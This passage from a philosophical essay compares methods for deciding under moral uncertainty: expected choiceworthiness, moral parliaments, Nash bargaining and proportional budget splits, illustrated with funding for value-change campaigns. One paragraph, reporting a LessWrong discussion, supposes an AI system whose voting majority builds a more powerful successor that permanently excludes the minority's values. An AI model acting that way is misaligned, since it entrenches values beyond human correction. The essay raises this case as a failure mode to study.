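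Timidity seems less prudent when applied to specific cases. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid theory implies that no prospect with a 9.9% chance of success could be better, however many lives it saved. Now suppose the raffle changes in steps. After the first step, winning gives a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. After the second, those numbers are 100,000 and 998. Each further step multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After 1,000 steps, the smaller number is zero, and the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives. If each step is an improvement, the final raffle is better than the original, and the timid theory is wrong. Timidity also makes the value of an act depend on remote facts. If value has a ceiling and distant galaxies already contain a great deal of it, ending extreme poverty on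 Earth might be a trivial improvement.

Recklessness also has absurd consequences. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected value is infinite, so someone who maximises expected value prefers the gamble to any payoff it could produce, and would always swap their winnings for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas prove that all reckless theories have a problem of this kind unless they give up some very plausible principle. Given weak assumptions, reckless people also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. A reckless civilisation might spend nearly all its resources looking for a way to produce infinite value, even if it could build a utopia instead and was almost sure the search would fail.

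Moral uncertainty then makes recklessness hard to avoid. Suppose every theory in which the chooser has credence ranks prospects by expected utility, and so does the chooser. Suppose also that the chooser never goes against a unanimous verdict of the theories. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the chooser's utility function is then a weighted sum of the theories' own functions,

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

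with every weight greater than zero. If any one of those functions is unbounded, so is the sum. Someone who is nearly certain of a timid theory must therefore be reckless if they have any credence in a reckless one. The argument needs no premise about how theories compare in scale, so doubts about intertheoretic comparisons don't answer it.

But Beckstead and Thomas assume that a bigger payoff is better on every theory. This is reasonable for years of happy life but often false for value changes. If one theory counts a lasting change as an unbounded gain and another counts it as an unbounded loss, the two can cancel only if their weights match exactly. Otherwise, even a slight difference in the weights makes the chooser reckless for or against the change, depending on which weight is larger.

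### What each remedy costs

One obvious remedy is to put a ceiling on the scores. Baker argues that nobody can simply declare that all plausible theories have one, because some do not. On the Total View, each additional happy person adds as much as the last. What a chooser can do is pass every theory's scores through a function that flattens out, for instance

U(x) = 100 × tanh(x / 100),

which leaves small scores almost unchanged and never goes above 100 or below −100. Baker offers this as a way to represent aversion to risk. In the running example with the fourth theory at 1%, the score of 10,000 becomes 100 and adds only one point to the average. Open reflection comes first with 14.6, followed by wider concern with 13.3 and maximising values with 12.1. The ceiling has removed the fourth theory's dominance and also taken away the lead that maximising values had before.

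The drawback is that the function hides real differences near the ceiling. Baker gives a choice in which one theory, with 49% credence, favours the first option by 100,000, and another, with 51%, favours the second by 10,000. After flattening, both stakes are about 100, so the second option wins because its theory has slightly more credence. The height of the ceiling also needs a justification. Someone who takes uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether to use a ceiling at all. The stakes of that question are far higher on plain MEC than on the bounded version, so any averaging over the two rules brings the fanaticism back. To avoid this, one would have to hold that people should follow the correct decision theory even when they don't know which it is. That resembles Harman's view of moral uncertainty, which defenders of MEC reject.

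Normalisation is a simpler way to limit the fourth theory, but under equal range the theory has the same effect whether it scores wider concern at 10,000 or at 10. Baker's example is someone evenly divided between Peter Singer's demanding view of aid and Dudeism, a half-serious religion that recommends taking it easy. It seems clear that they should put much more effort into aid than into bowling, because little is lost if Dudeism is true and they ignore it. Giving the two theories equal influence removes that reason. Someone who doesn't find the fourth theory credible will welcome this limit on its influence, but to someone who thinks that it might be right and that digital minds might one day number in the trillions, the limit looks like a refusal to consider the possibility.

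Another approach is to ignore small credences. With a simple cut-off, as with My Favourite Theory, the result depends on how theories are divided. Splitting a theory with 1% credence into ten equally likely versions would take each below a threshold of 0.5%. A cut-off also ignores small chances that people rightly care about. A lottery with a tiny chance of doom and a near-certain prize of a penny would count as a free penny. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that someone almost certain of consequentialism may still be right to balk at killing one person for a somewhat greater good, because of a small remaining credence that killing is deeply wrong.

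Baker considers a more principled filter: leaving out only the theories we know to be false. Perhaps we know that a mugger who promises astronomical rewards is lying. But nobody knows that every absolutist theory is false, or that the far future doesn't matter enormously. Nor can anyone know that a theory is false merely because its stakes are just above the threshold for fanaticism, since they would have judged a theory just below it the same way and might have been wrong.

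Szabo and colleagues trim each option's scores instead of excluding whole theories from the decision. Their trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest scores, up to a credence of k at each end, and averages the rest. They prove that this method can't be fanatical for credences up to k, though it can be for larger ones. With k at 5%, the running example returns to its original order, and maximising values leads with 18.8. But the choice of k can matter a great deal. At 29%, the method discards the suffering-focused view's low score for maximising values, whose average rises to 26.7. At 30%, it also discards the total-welfare view's high score, and the average falls to −3.0.

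Their other method ranks options by the median score, the one with at most half the credence on higher scores and at most half on lower ones. (If two scores qualify, it takes their average.) They prove that this method is not fanatical at all, but adding the fourth theory at 1% still changes the winner in the running example. Open reflection leads wider concern by 10.5 to 4 without that theory and trails it by 6 to 10 with it. A score of 11 would have had the same effect as 10,000, because the common-sense view had exactly half the credence and adding any theory at 1% reduced its share to 49.5%. Szabo and colleagues would call this breaking a tie, which they regard as reasonable. A more serious drawback, which they acknowledge, is that a theory with more than half the credence determines the ranking, whatever the stakes on the other theories. If the common-sense view had 52%, gains and losses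 to animals that it leaves out would not affect the median, however large they were. They suggest a moderate amount of trimming as a compromise but leave open how much.

The remaining option is to accept the result. This is hard because, as Barrett argues in *In Defence of Moderation*, a decision theory should help people promote what they value, and here it recommends acts that almost certainly achieve nothing. Wilkinson argues that the alternatives are worse. Anyone who rejects every fanatical verdict must either let tiny changes in a lottery make an absurd difference or let uncertainty about unrelated matters affect how they rank lotteries. Beckstead and Thomas find similar problems with timidity. But Wilkinson defends fanaticism about empirical uncertainty, and the defence extends to moral theories only if their scores share a scale, which sceptics about intertheoretic comparison deny.

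According to Baker, anyone who accepts fanaticism about moral theories would have to make the search for high-stakes theories a top priority, and that search would soon lead out of philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism. A funder of value changes would have to spend less time studying campaigns and more time comparing minute credences in theories that almost nobody holds. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a response to Beckstead and Thomas, Eric Schwitzgebel instead thinks that formal decision theory breaks down when values are huge, and that people can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. That is sensible advice for a dying person dealing with the devil, but it helps a funder less. Lasting value changes are attractive largely because their stakes may be huge, and somebody still has to rank them.

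Baker suspects that averaging itself is the problem, since it is hard for any method that multiplies credences by stakes to be sensitive to stakes without being fanatical. A moral parliament would instead give each theory delegates in proportion to its credence, so the fourth theory would have one delegate in a hundred, whatever value it assigned to wider concern.

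## Deciding by votes in a moral parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested such a parliament in 2006 and developed the idea with Toby Ord. The theories' delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Bostrom (2009) called the parliament a kind of metaphor that is not exactly right but perhaps points in the right direction.

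Bostrom gives the example of someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates would get their way on most questions, but the utilitarian delegates could trade their influence over those questions for a concession on something they consider extremely important. The person might then donate part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise live selfishly.

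Newberry and Ord turned this sketch into a fuller procedure. Applied to the running example, it has five steps:

1. **Seats.** Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence. In a parliament of 100, the total-welfare view has 30, the suffering-focused view 20 and the common-sense view 50.
2. **Motions.** The chooser decides which questions to put to the parliament and lists the options for each. Newberry and Ord leave this to common sense, and suggest questions with real moral stakes and fairly well-defined options.
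3. **Negotiation.** Delegates may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise.
4. **Voting.** Each delegate votes for one option per motion, in the belief that a lottery will pick the winner and that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.
5. **Decision.** The option with the most votes wins. There is no lottery, but the delegates don't know that.

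Newberry and Ord call the voting system the delegates think is in use "proportional chances voting". In their proposal, the lottery never actually takes place, because it would sometimes pick an option that nearly everybody rejects. The deception works because the delegates are imaginary and know only what the chooser imagines they know, whereas members of a real parliament would soon notice it.

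### Why even a large majority would bargain

Under ordinary majority voting, 51 delegates can ignore the other 49. The imagined lottery takes away that power. Suppose a parliament has to decide whether people should settle other planets, and the two theories represented in it score the options like this:

| Option | Common-sense view (90 delegates) | Suffering-focused view (10 delegates) |
|---|---|---|
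| Settlement without restrictions | 10 | 0 |
| Settlement under strict rules against suffering | 9 | 80 |
| No settlement | −20 | 100 |

Under majority rule, the parliament would choose settlement without restrictions. But if the delegates expect a lottery and all vote for their favourites, there is a 10% chance of no settlement. The lottery is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7 on the common-sense view and 0.1 × 100 = 10 on the suffering-focused view. Settlement under strict rules is worth 9 and 80 respectively, so both sides gain by agreeing to vote for it.

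The compromise also depends on delegates keeping their promises. If the minority votes for strict rules and the majority goes back to its favourite, the majority gets 9.9 instead of 9. If only the minority cheats, it gets 82 instead of 80. Each side does better by voting for its favourite whatever the other side does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

Bostrom also wanted to rule out blackmail, though he had no full account of what that meant. Without a ban on threats, extreme scores would regain much of the influence that a parliament is supposed to deny them. A single delegate out of 100 could threaten to vote for an option that scores −10,000 under another theory, which would be an expected loss of 100 under that theory.

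A moral parliament allocates seats by credence alone, so a theory gains no seats by assigning larger scores. If the fourth theory in the previous section's example scored wider moral concern at 10,000 instead of 10, this would affect only how its one delegate used their vote. The delegate might, for instance, trade their vote on every other motion for a few extra votes on the motion for wider moral concern.

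This restraint is a drawback when the delegates have nothing to trade. A 2014 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, includes a case with a single decision between two options. Option A is vastly worse than B on one theory and a tiny bit better on the other, which is slightly more probable. With no compromise available and no other motions, the parliament chooses A, as My Favourite Theory would. Contributors suggested making the delegates bargain before they know which decisions will arise, or adding dummy motions to give them something to trade. Both suggestions imply that a parliament takes account of stakes only if its agenda is long enough.

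### The four interventions put to a vote

If the delegates in the running example all vote for their favourites, spreading maximising values gets 30%, anti-suffering norms 20% and open reflection 50%. On the total-welfare view, the imagined lottery is worth

0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × (−20) + 0.5 × 30 = 41.

By the same calculation, the lottery is worth 5.5 on the suffering-focused view and 1.6 on the common-sense view. Guaranteed open reflection would be worth 30 on the total-welfare view, 15 on the suffering-focused view and 6 on the common-sense view. The suffering-focused and common-sense delegates would swap the lottery for it, but the total-welfare delegates would refuse because they would lose 11 points.

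They might accept something less. If all 20 suffering-focused delegates and 13 of the total-welfare delegates switch to open reflection, it has an 83% chance of winning the lottery, and maximising values has 17%. This is worth about 41.9 on the suffering-focused view, 5.7 on the total-welfare view and 4.0 on the common-sense view, an improvement on all three. But the same two groups could do better for themselves if all 20 suffering-focused delegates and 18 total-welfare delegates switched to wider moral concern instead. That deal is worth 42.2 and 6.5 to them, but only 1.5 on the common-sense view, slightly less than before any deal.

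The procedure does not determine which deal the delegates would make. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, objects that this leaves Bostrom's model underspecified, and fills the gap with a formal theory of bargaining. The gap does not change the result here, since open reflection gets the most votes under either deal or without one. The total-welfare delegates could still complain. They agreed to a lottery worth about 42 and got an outcome worth 30, because the chance of maximising values that they had bargained for did not exist.

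Open reflection also wins every vote between two options. It beats maximising values and wider concern by 70 to 30, anti-suffering norms by 80 to 20, and doing nothing by 100 to 0. This is stronger support than a plurality, which can depend on how the chooser lists the options. Suppose the list has three nearly identical versions of open reflection, and the common-sense delegates split 17, 17 and 16 among them. Maximising values then wins with 30 votes, although 70 delegates think it worse than doing nothing. Delegates who believe the lottery will decide the outcome would see no danger in splitting their votes, because they expect the chances of the three versions to add up. One contributor to the *Polymath-style attack* discussion suggested avoiding this by voting on two options at a time, or by letting delegates approve as many options as they like.

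### Do averages miss good compromises?

In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% that the welfare of all animals does, and 20% in an absolute rule against eating pork. My Favourite Theory picks the pie. My Favourite Option picks the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. The curry has only a 30% chance, but none of the delegates would strongly object to it. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry, and that MEC would probably agree.

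Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament finds compromises that MEC misses. Options can be plotted on a graph, with one theory's scores on the vertical axis and the other's on the horizontal. Option A is excellent on the first theory and barely acceptable on the second, and B is the reverse. Many people would prefer an option C that is reasonably good on both. Options with the same expected choiceworthiness lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the credences and on the exchange rate between the theories. MEC picks the option on the line farthest to the top right. If C lies below the line from A to B, MEC always picks A or B, whatever the slope. If C lies above it, MEC picks C only for some slopes, and Newberry and Ord say that this range is narrow.

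With A at 10 and 0, B at 0 and 10, and C at 6 and 6, MEC picks C only if the credence in the first theory is between 40% and 60%. The running example is similar if the chooser has credence in only the total-welfare and suffering-focused views. Taking the values at face value, MEC then picks wider moral concern only if the credence in the total-welfare view is between 40% and about 45%. At 48%, it picks maximising values, by 27.2 to 24.4. A parliament with 48 and 52 delegates could instead choose wider concern. On the total-welfare view, wider concern is worth 40 and the lottery between the two favourites is worth 37.6. On the suffering-focused view, they are worth 10 and 6.8, so both groups have reason to vote for wider concern.

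A defender of MEC can answer that the width of the range depends on how good the compromise is, and that MEC rejects only compromises that give up a lot on at least one theory. In MacAskill and Ord's version of Susan's case, she can give a drug to a human patient, split it between the human and a chimpanzee, or give it to the chimpanzee. The human's welfare would be 50, 49 or 0, and the chimpanzee's 0, 49 or 100. Splitting the drug scores 49 out of 50 if only human welfare matters, and 98 out of 100 if both matter equally. MEC recommends splitting it for any credence in the human-only view from about 4% to about 98%.

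The argument is weaker for options below the line. If C scores 4 on both theories, a coin toss between A and B has an expected score of 5 on both, so two equal groups of delegates who expected a lottery would turn C down. The same is true for any division of seats, because the lottery between the two favourites always lies on the line from A to B, and no point below that line is better than the lottery on both theories. The parliament Newberry and Ord describe could therefore not agree unanimously on such an option.

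Greaves adds that people's wish to hedge is just as strong when they are uncertain about ordinary facts, so it gives no special reason to abandon averaging for moral questions. She also notes that MEC recommends middle options when the extremes bring diminishing returns. Newberry and Ord's remaining argument concerns compromises like wider concern in the example above, which both theories prefer to the lottery but MEC rejects. Whether MEC is wrong to reject them depends on whether its exchange rate between the theories is meaningful. If a point is worth the same on both theories, the compromise gives up more on one than it gains on the other, after weighting by credence.

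### Other methods as parliaments

Newberry and Ord point out that the rival methods are themselves parliaments with different rules. My Favourite Theory gives all power to the largest party. My Favourite Option is approval voting, in which delegates approve every option their theory permits. MEC is range voting, in which each delegate scores every option and the highest total wins. Under both voting rules, delegates may not make deals or vote strategically. The table shows what each method would choose in the running example.

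| Rules of the parliament | Equivalent method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The largest party decides | My Favourite Theory | Open reflection |
| Delegates approve what their theory permits | My Favourite Option | Open reflection, with 50 approvals |
| Delegates report scores on a common scale | MEC at face value | Maximising values, by 1,900 points to 1,500 |
| Delegates score their worst option 0 and their best 1 | MEC with equal ranges | Open reflection, with about 75 points |

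Range voting depends on the ban on strategic voting, because on a common scale with no upper limit, a delegate who wanted to win could multiply all their scores by a million. MEC has to assume that delegates score honestly, and much of the dispute about intertheoretic comparisons is over whether there are any facts about how choiceworthiness compares across theories for honest scores to reflect.

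Newberry and Ord admit that this flexibility may make the parliament look empty, since a framework that can reproduce every method doesn't favour any of them. It also exposes their proposal to an objection that MEC avoids, because defenders of MEC can appeal to expected utility theory, while political theory has no standard as widely accepted. Real parliaments differ in almost every respect, and impossibility theorems show that every voting method has at least one serious theoretical defect. Finding the best constitution for a moral parliament might be about as hard as finding the ideal form of government. Newberry and Ord regard this as a challenge rather than a refutation, and think that in practice people may find it easier to imagine a debate among delegates than to estimate expected choiceworthiness. That seems right for a choice of dinner, but two people who imagine the same debate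 about a value change could easily report different winners, and they would have no calculation to show who was wrong.

### Cycles and the size of the agenda

Votes between two options at a time can go round in a circle. Newberry and Ord show this with three theories, each with a third of the seats:

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Second |
| B | Second | Best | Worst |
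| C | Worst | Second | Best |

The votes form a cycle in which A beats B by two thirds to one third, B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A. Negotiation doesn't help when only two options are available, because delegates have nothing else to offer each other. The same pattern trapped Ursula under My Favourite Option. Newberry and Ord think such cycles are almost unavoidable for a method that avoids fanaticism, given the proof that every method is reckless, timid or intransitive.

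Separate votes can also produce a set of decisions that every delegate would reject as a package. The three proposals from the discussion of Lockhart's rule would each pass by two votes to one, though together they would leave every theory 8 points worse off. Delegates who considered all three at once would see that rejecting them all was better for everybody.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a case in which a larger agenda produces a good compromise. Jenny divides her credence equally between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to reducing extinction risk or to helping homeless people. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly favours not killing and slightly favours helping the homeless.

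If Jenny's parliament votes on the two questions separately, each vote is a tie, and the imagined lottery gives each of the four combinations a 25% chance. With Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's scores, this lottery is worth 0 on both theories. In a single vote on the combinations, each group can give way on the question it cares less about, and the delegates can agree to let the two die and fund the work on extinction risk. That combination scores 9 on both theories, where the maximum is 10.

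Newberry and Ord think that putting every decision of a lifetime on a single agenda would remove the problem of packages that everybody rejects, but nobody could work out what such a parliament would decide. They recommend agendas of the usual size and accept that the results will sometimes be inconsistent.

### When the vote changes the parliament

Value changes make it harder to keep the agenda small because their effects extend to other decisions. A successful campaign for anti-suffering norms, for example, would influence later decisions about whether to settle other planets or create digital minds. Suppose the total-welfare delegates support the campaign now in exchange for votes on those later motions. Institutions that have adopted the norms may already have decided these questions by then, in which case the votes will have little effect. To make a fair trade, the delegates would have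 to consider the campaign together with all the decisions it is likely to affect. For a change that lasts centuries, that is close to putting every decision on a single agenda, which is impossible.

The campaign may also change the chooser's credences, and so the number of seats each theory has. In the earlier example, success for the anti-suffering campaign led to credences of 0.15, 0.6 and 0.25. The common-sense view scores that campaign at 2, slightly better than doing nothing, but its delegates would lose half their seats. If they cared about later votes, they would have reason to oppose a project their own theory favours. They would be voting partly on who sits in the next parliament, so the result would reflect the project's merits less closely.

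Contributors to the *Polymath-style attack* discussion considered two versions of this difficulty. The first was that delegates might insure one another against losing seats when credences change, though the contributor who raised it thought such agreements would mostly complicate the mathematics. The second involved an AI system that takes its values from a voting arrangement and is designing a more powerful successor. A majority of the theories can outvote the rest and build a successor that represents only the majority, which excludes the others for good. Workshops on the problem found no voting rule that reliably prevented this. Another contributor thought the imagined lottery might help, because delegates who didn't know which exclusions would come up would have reason to agree in advance to oppose them all. But some might refuse if they expected a chance to exclude their opponents first.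 Theories that together hold a majority could do much the same to a human chooser, by backing a campaign that would leave the chooser with no credence in the others.

Fixing the seats at today's credences would remove the incentive to campaign for seats, but it would also ignore whatever the chooser later learned about ethics. Alternatively, the delegates could agree on a plan that covers every way the credences might change, weighted by how likely each one is. To help judge value changes, the plan would have to let seats move when good arguments change the chooser's mind and keep them fixed when only social pressure from the campaign does. The delegates would probably disagree about which of the two had caused a given change.

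## Deciding by bargaining or by splitting the budget

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the vote and keep the bargaining. Their players are the moral theories in which the chooser has some credence, and each player's preferences follow its theory's scores. The options include mixtures, such as a 70% chance of funding one project and a 30% chance of funding another. The model also has a disagreement point, which fixes what each theory gets if the talks fail, and no player accepts a deal that scores below it. Among the acceptable deals, the chooser takes the one with the largest product

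N(a) = (CW₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (CW₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (CWₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ.

Here dᵢ is the disagreement point's score on theory i, and the exponent pᵢ is the chooser's credence in that theory. The formula multiplies the gains over the disagreement point on each theory, and gains on more probable theories affect the result more.

This is a weighted form of the Nash bargaining solution. In 1950 John Nash showed that the unweighted form, in which all players have the same exponent, is the only rule that meets four conditions. The chosen deal doesn't depend on the units in which players measure their preferences. No other deal is better than the chosen one for one player and at least as good for the rest. Players in identical positions do equally well. Removing a deal that the players would have rejected doesn't change their choice. Other things being equal, the rule favours even gains, so a deal worth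 4 points to each of two players (4 × 4 = 16) beats one worth 2 to one and 6 to the other (2 × 6 = 12).

Real negotiators have a disagreement point because something happens if they walk away. Bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, so somebody has to choose the point. A simple choice is each theory's worst score among the options, which in the running example means −20 on the total-welfare view, −40 on the suffering-focused view and −6 on the common-sense view. The gains over those scores, and the resulting products, are:

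| Intervention | Total-welfare gain | Suffering-focused gain | Common-sense gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting open moral reflection | 50 | 55 | 12 | 25.0 |
| Widening moral concern | 60 | 50 | 4 | 14.9 |
| Doing nothing | 20 | 40 | 6 | 12.6 |
| Spreading maximising values | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spreading anti-suffering norms | 0 | 90 | 8 | 0 |

Spreading maximising values is the worst option on two theories and spreading anti-suffering norms is the worst on the third, so each scores zero on at least one theory, which makes its product zero. Mixing options doesn't improve on open reflection alone. For instance, a 95% chance of open reflection and a 5% chance of spreading maximising values scores 24.6.

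### Doing without a common scale

If the common-sense scores were all ten times larger, the gains in that column would be too, and every product would rise by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. The order would stay the same, with open reflection at 79.0, wider concern at 47.2 and doing nothing at 39.8. Under MEC, the same change of unit moved maximising values from first place to below zero. Adding a constant to every score in a column also makes no difference, because the disagreement point shifts by the same amount. The chooser therefore does not have to decide how many points on one theory equal a point on another.

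It also doesn't matter how finely the chooser divides the theories, since x^0.25 × x^0.25 = x^0.5. Splitting the common-sense view into two versions changed the verdict of My Favourite Theory, but it leaves every product unchanged.

The rule still responds to stakes in one sense, because it compares how much options matter on the same theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example in which option A scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, option C scores 0 and 1, and option B scores 0.7 on both. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst score, bargaining selects B for any credence in the first theory between 0.3 and 0.7. MEC with equal ranges selects B over the same range, and the two methods often agree.

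When there are only two options, a theory has no other choice to compare this one with, so the stakes don't affect the bargain. Greaves considers someone who is 90% confident that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and gives 10% credence to its being seriously wrong. MEC would probably recommend refraining, whereas the bargain is a 90% chance of eating the meat.

Bargaining ignores how stakes compare across theories, which is a defect for anyone who thinks they can be compared. Lloyd (2022), in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, raises this objection against a related bargaining theory of his own. If the chooser moves credence from a theory to a version of it with stakes a hundred times higher, the theory gains a lot of influence under MEC but none under bargaining. Lloyd replies that no such comparisons exist. MacAskill and colleagues thought the comparison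 obvious for two forms of utilitarianism that differ only over whether animals count, but Lloyd disputes even that case. He argues that one could equally say human welfare matters less on the view that counts animals, because a utilitarian who holds it sometimes accepts a human loss for an animal's gain, and one who counts only humans never does. This seems strained, since coming to care about animals needn't make a person's pain seem any less bad.

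### Giving each theory a share of the money

A simpler way to respect several theories is to divide the budget among them. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the case of Jane, who is giving away her fortune and cannot decide between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They find it intuitive that she should split the money in proportion to her credences. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that directed billions of dollars for Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, did something similar and called it "worldview diversification".

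MEC rarely supports such a split. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in the first theory, on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in the second, on which the reverse is true. If a point is worth the same on both, then with d% of the money going to deworming, the average is

0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d.

Each extra percentage point of the budget for deworming raises the average, so under MEC deworming should get everything. Splitting the money would be best only if returns diminished at a suitable rate or the two causes tied.

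Kaczmarek and colleagues call their alternative the Moral Marketplace Theory. Each moral theory has a representative who owns a share of the budget equal to the chooser's credence in that theory. Representatives may spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another, but they sign a contract only if it improves on what would happen without one. The proportional split is therefore the disagreement point. Jane's representatives have nothing to offer each other, so each spends its own share and the budget is split 60/40.

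Lloyd's property rights theory starts from the same point, by analogy with a market where people with incompatible wishes own and trade things. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, describes a looser version, internal bargaining, which relies on ordinary intuitions about how people strike deals. On all three accounts, a demanding theory determines how to use only its own share of the budget. If someone has 10% credence in Peter Singer's view of aid and 90% in common-sense morality, Plant would expect them to give away roughly 10% of their money, perhaps a bit more.

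These proposals work better for dividing budgets than for choosing between indivisible acts. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider someone with 10% credence that it is right to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others. One version of their theory gives each representative a lottery ticket, so there is a 10% chance that the man dies. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their second version lets the representatives make their deals and then, instead of holding the lottery, chooses the option most likely to win it, which in this case is not pushing.

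### When campaigns undo each other

In the running example, a proportional split has the total-welfare representative spend 30% of the budget on maximising values, the suffering-focused representative 20% on anti-suffering norms and the common-sense representative 50% on open reflection. If returns are constant, so that a project with 30% of the budget achieves 30% of its full score on every theory, the split scores 41 on the total-welfare view, 5.5 on the suffering-focused view and 1.6 on the common-sense view. These scores are the same as for a lottery between the theories' favourites.

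Half of this budget pays for two campaigns that work against each other. On the suffering-focused view, the campaign for maximising values does 12 points of harm and the campaign for anti-suffering norms does 10 points of good. On the common-sense view, the two campaigns together lose 1.4 points. So on two of the three theories, it would be better not to spend that half of the budget.

All three representatives can do better than under the proportional split. If the suffering-focused representative puts its whole 20% into open reflection and the total-welfare representative moves 14 of its 30 percentage points there, open reflection gets 84% of the budget and maximising values gets 16%. The scores on the three theories are then about 41.2, 6.2 and 4.1. With these two projects, the share for maximising values has to stay within a narrow range. Below about 15.7%, the total-welfare representative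 would rather have no deal, and above about 17.3%, the suffering-focused representative would.

Kaczmarek and colleagues describe an extreme case of this. Jane divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. A fertility programme would lead to two extra births and a contraception programme to two fewer. If f, c and m are the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria prevention, the two theories' scores are

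10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

An equal split between fertility and contraception scores 0 on both theories, the same as if Jane had kept her money. But each representative does better by funding its favourite, whatever the other does. A binding contract to give everything to malaria prevention scores 3 on both theories and is the Nash bargaining solution.

Plant argues for splitting the money when priorities are unrelated and for trade when they conflict. Deworming and soup kitchens are unrelated, because neither hinders the other. Campaigns for rival values conflict almost by definition, since the success of one makes people less likely to adopt the other's values. A funder who likes the fairness of a proportional split should therefore treat it as the starting point for negotiation.

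Trade doesn't always achieve much. Plant points out that if one theory's representative has £1,000 and the opposing theory's has £1, the richer one may prefer to let the poorer one undo a little of its work. Constant returns are also a strong assumption for campaigns. A movement with 16% of the money it needs may never reach the public, or the first 16% may pay for the few people who matter most. Opposed campaigns may also affect each other in ways the scores leave out, for example by giving each other something to rally against.

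### What happens if the talks fail

The disagreement point affects the outcome, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no uniquely right way to choose it. In the running example, three natural choices lead to two different bargains:

| Disagreement point | Scores there | Resulting bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Each theory's worst score | −20, −40, −6 | Everything to open reflection |
| Doing nothing | 0, 0, 0 | Everything to open reflection |
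| Lottery between favourites, or proportional split | 41, 5.5, 1.6 | About 81% to open reflection, 16% to maximising values and 3% to wider concern |

In the third row, the total-welfare representative can demand money for maximising values because a breakdown in bargaining would be worth 41 on its theory, compared with 30 for open reflection alone. In the first two rows, a breakdown would be much worse on that theory, so the representative settles for open reflection.

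Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would choose whichever disagreement point makes bargaining theory give satisfactory results. Kaczmarek and colleagues think theirs, a split of the budget, is better justified because it follows from the idea that each moral theory is entitled to its share. That is a reason only for someone who already accepts the entitlement. It is odd to suppose that a false moral theory is entitled to anything, but the alternatives have no better basis.

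Using worst scores also brings back the problem from Abdullah's grant programme. Without the rat experiments, the worst scores are 10 and 0, and bargaining selects disease eradication. Including the rat experiments changes the worst scores to −50 and 0. Cash transfers then win with a product of about 24.5, compared with 24.2 for disease eradication, so a hopeless application has again changed the winner. Counting only undominated options again fixes this.

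Lloyd also objects that the Nash formula penalises risk-averse theories. Suppose a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. If h is the share of the money that goes to health, the first theory's score is √h and the second's is 1 − h. Because of the square root, the first theory ranks a certain 50% share above an even chance of all or nothing. With the lottery as the disagreement point, health gets only about half the money instead of 60%, because its representative accepts a smaller share to avoid the gamble. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share. Lloyd's other objection is that the formula works only for theories that evaluate gambles by expected value, which excludes any theory that gives extra weight to the worst outcome.

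Lloyd therefore proposes a different rule, Position Maximin. It considers only deals that are acceptable to every theory and that can't be improved for one theory without making another worse off. A theory's satisfaction with a deal is the fraction of these deals that it ranks no higher than that deal, and the rule picks the deal with the highest minimum satisfaction. Suppose three theories rank three such deals, from best to worst, as X, Y, Z; Z, Y, X; and Y, X, Z. The minimum satisfaction is 1/3 for X and Z and 2/3 for Y, so the rule picks Y. This avoids both objections, but the result depends on how many deals there are and how one counts them.

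Kaczmarek and colleagues keep the Nash formula but leave out the exponents, because the credences already determine how much money each representative has. This omission matters in the running example, though they regard it as unimportant for their purposes. Without exponents, the bargain gives about 71% of the budget to open reflection and just under 15% each to maximising values and wider concern. If the chooser then counts the common-sense view as two identical theories, each with a quarter of the budget, the figures become roughly 81%, 16% and 3%. Counting a theory twice should not shift a tenth of the budget, and including the exponents would prevent this.

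### One decision or several

Bargaining has the same problem as a parliament with Jenny's two choices, which are whether to kill one person or let two die, and where to give $1 million. If she considers them separately, each has only two options and the bargain is a coin toss. If she considers them together, the bargain is the same compromise as before, which is to let the two die and fund the work on extinction risk.

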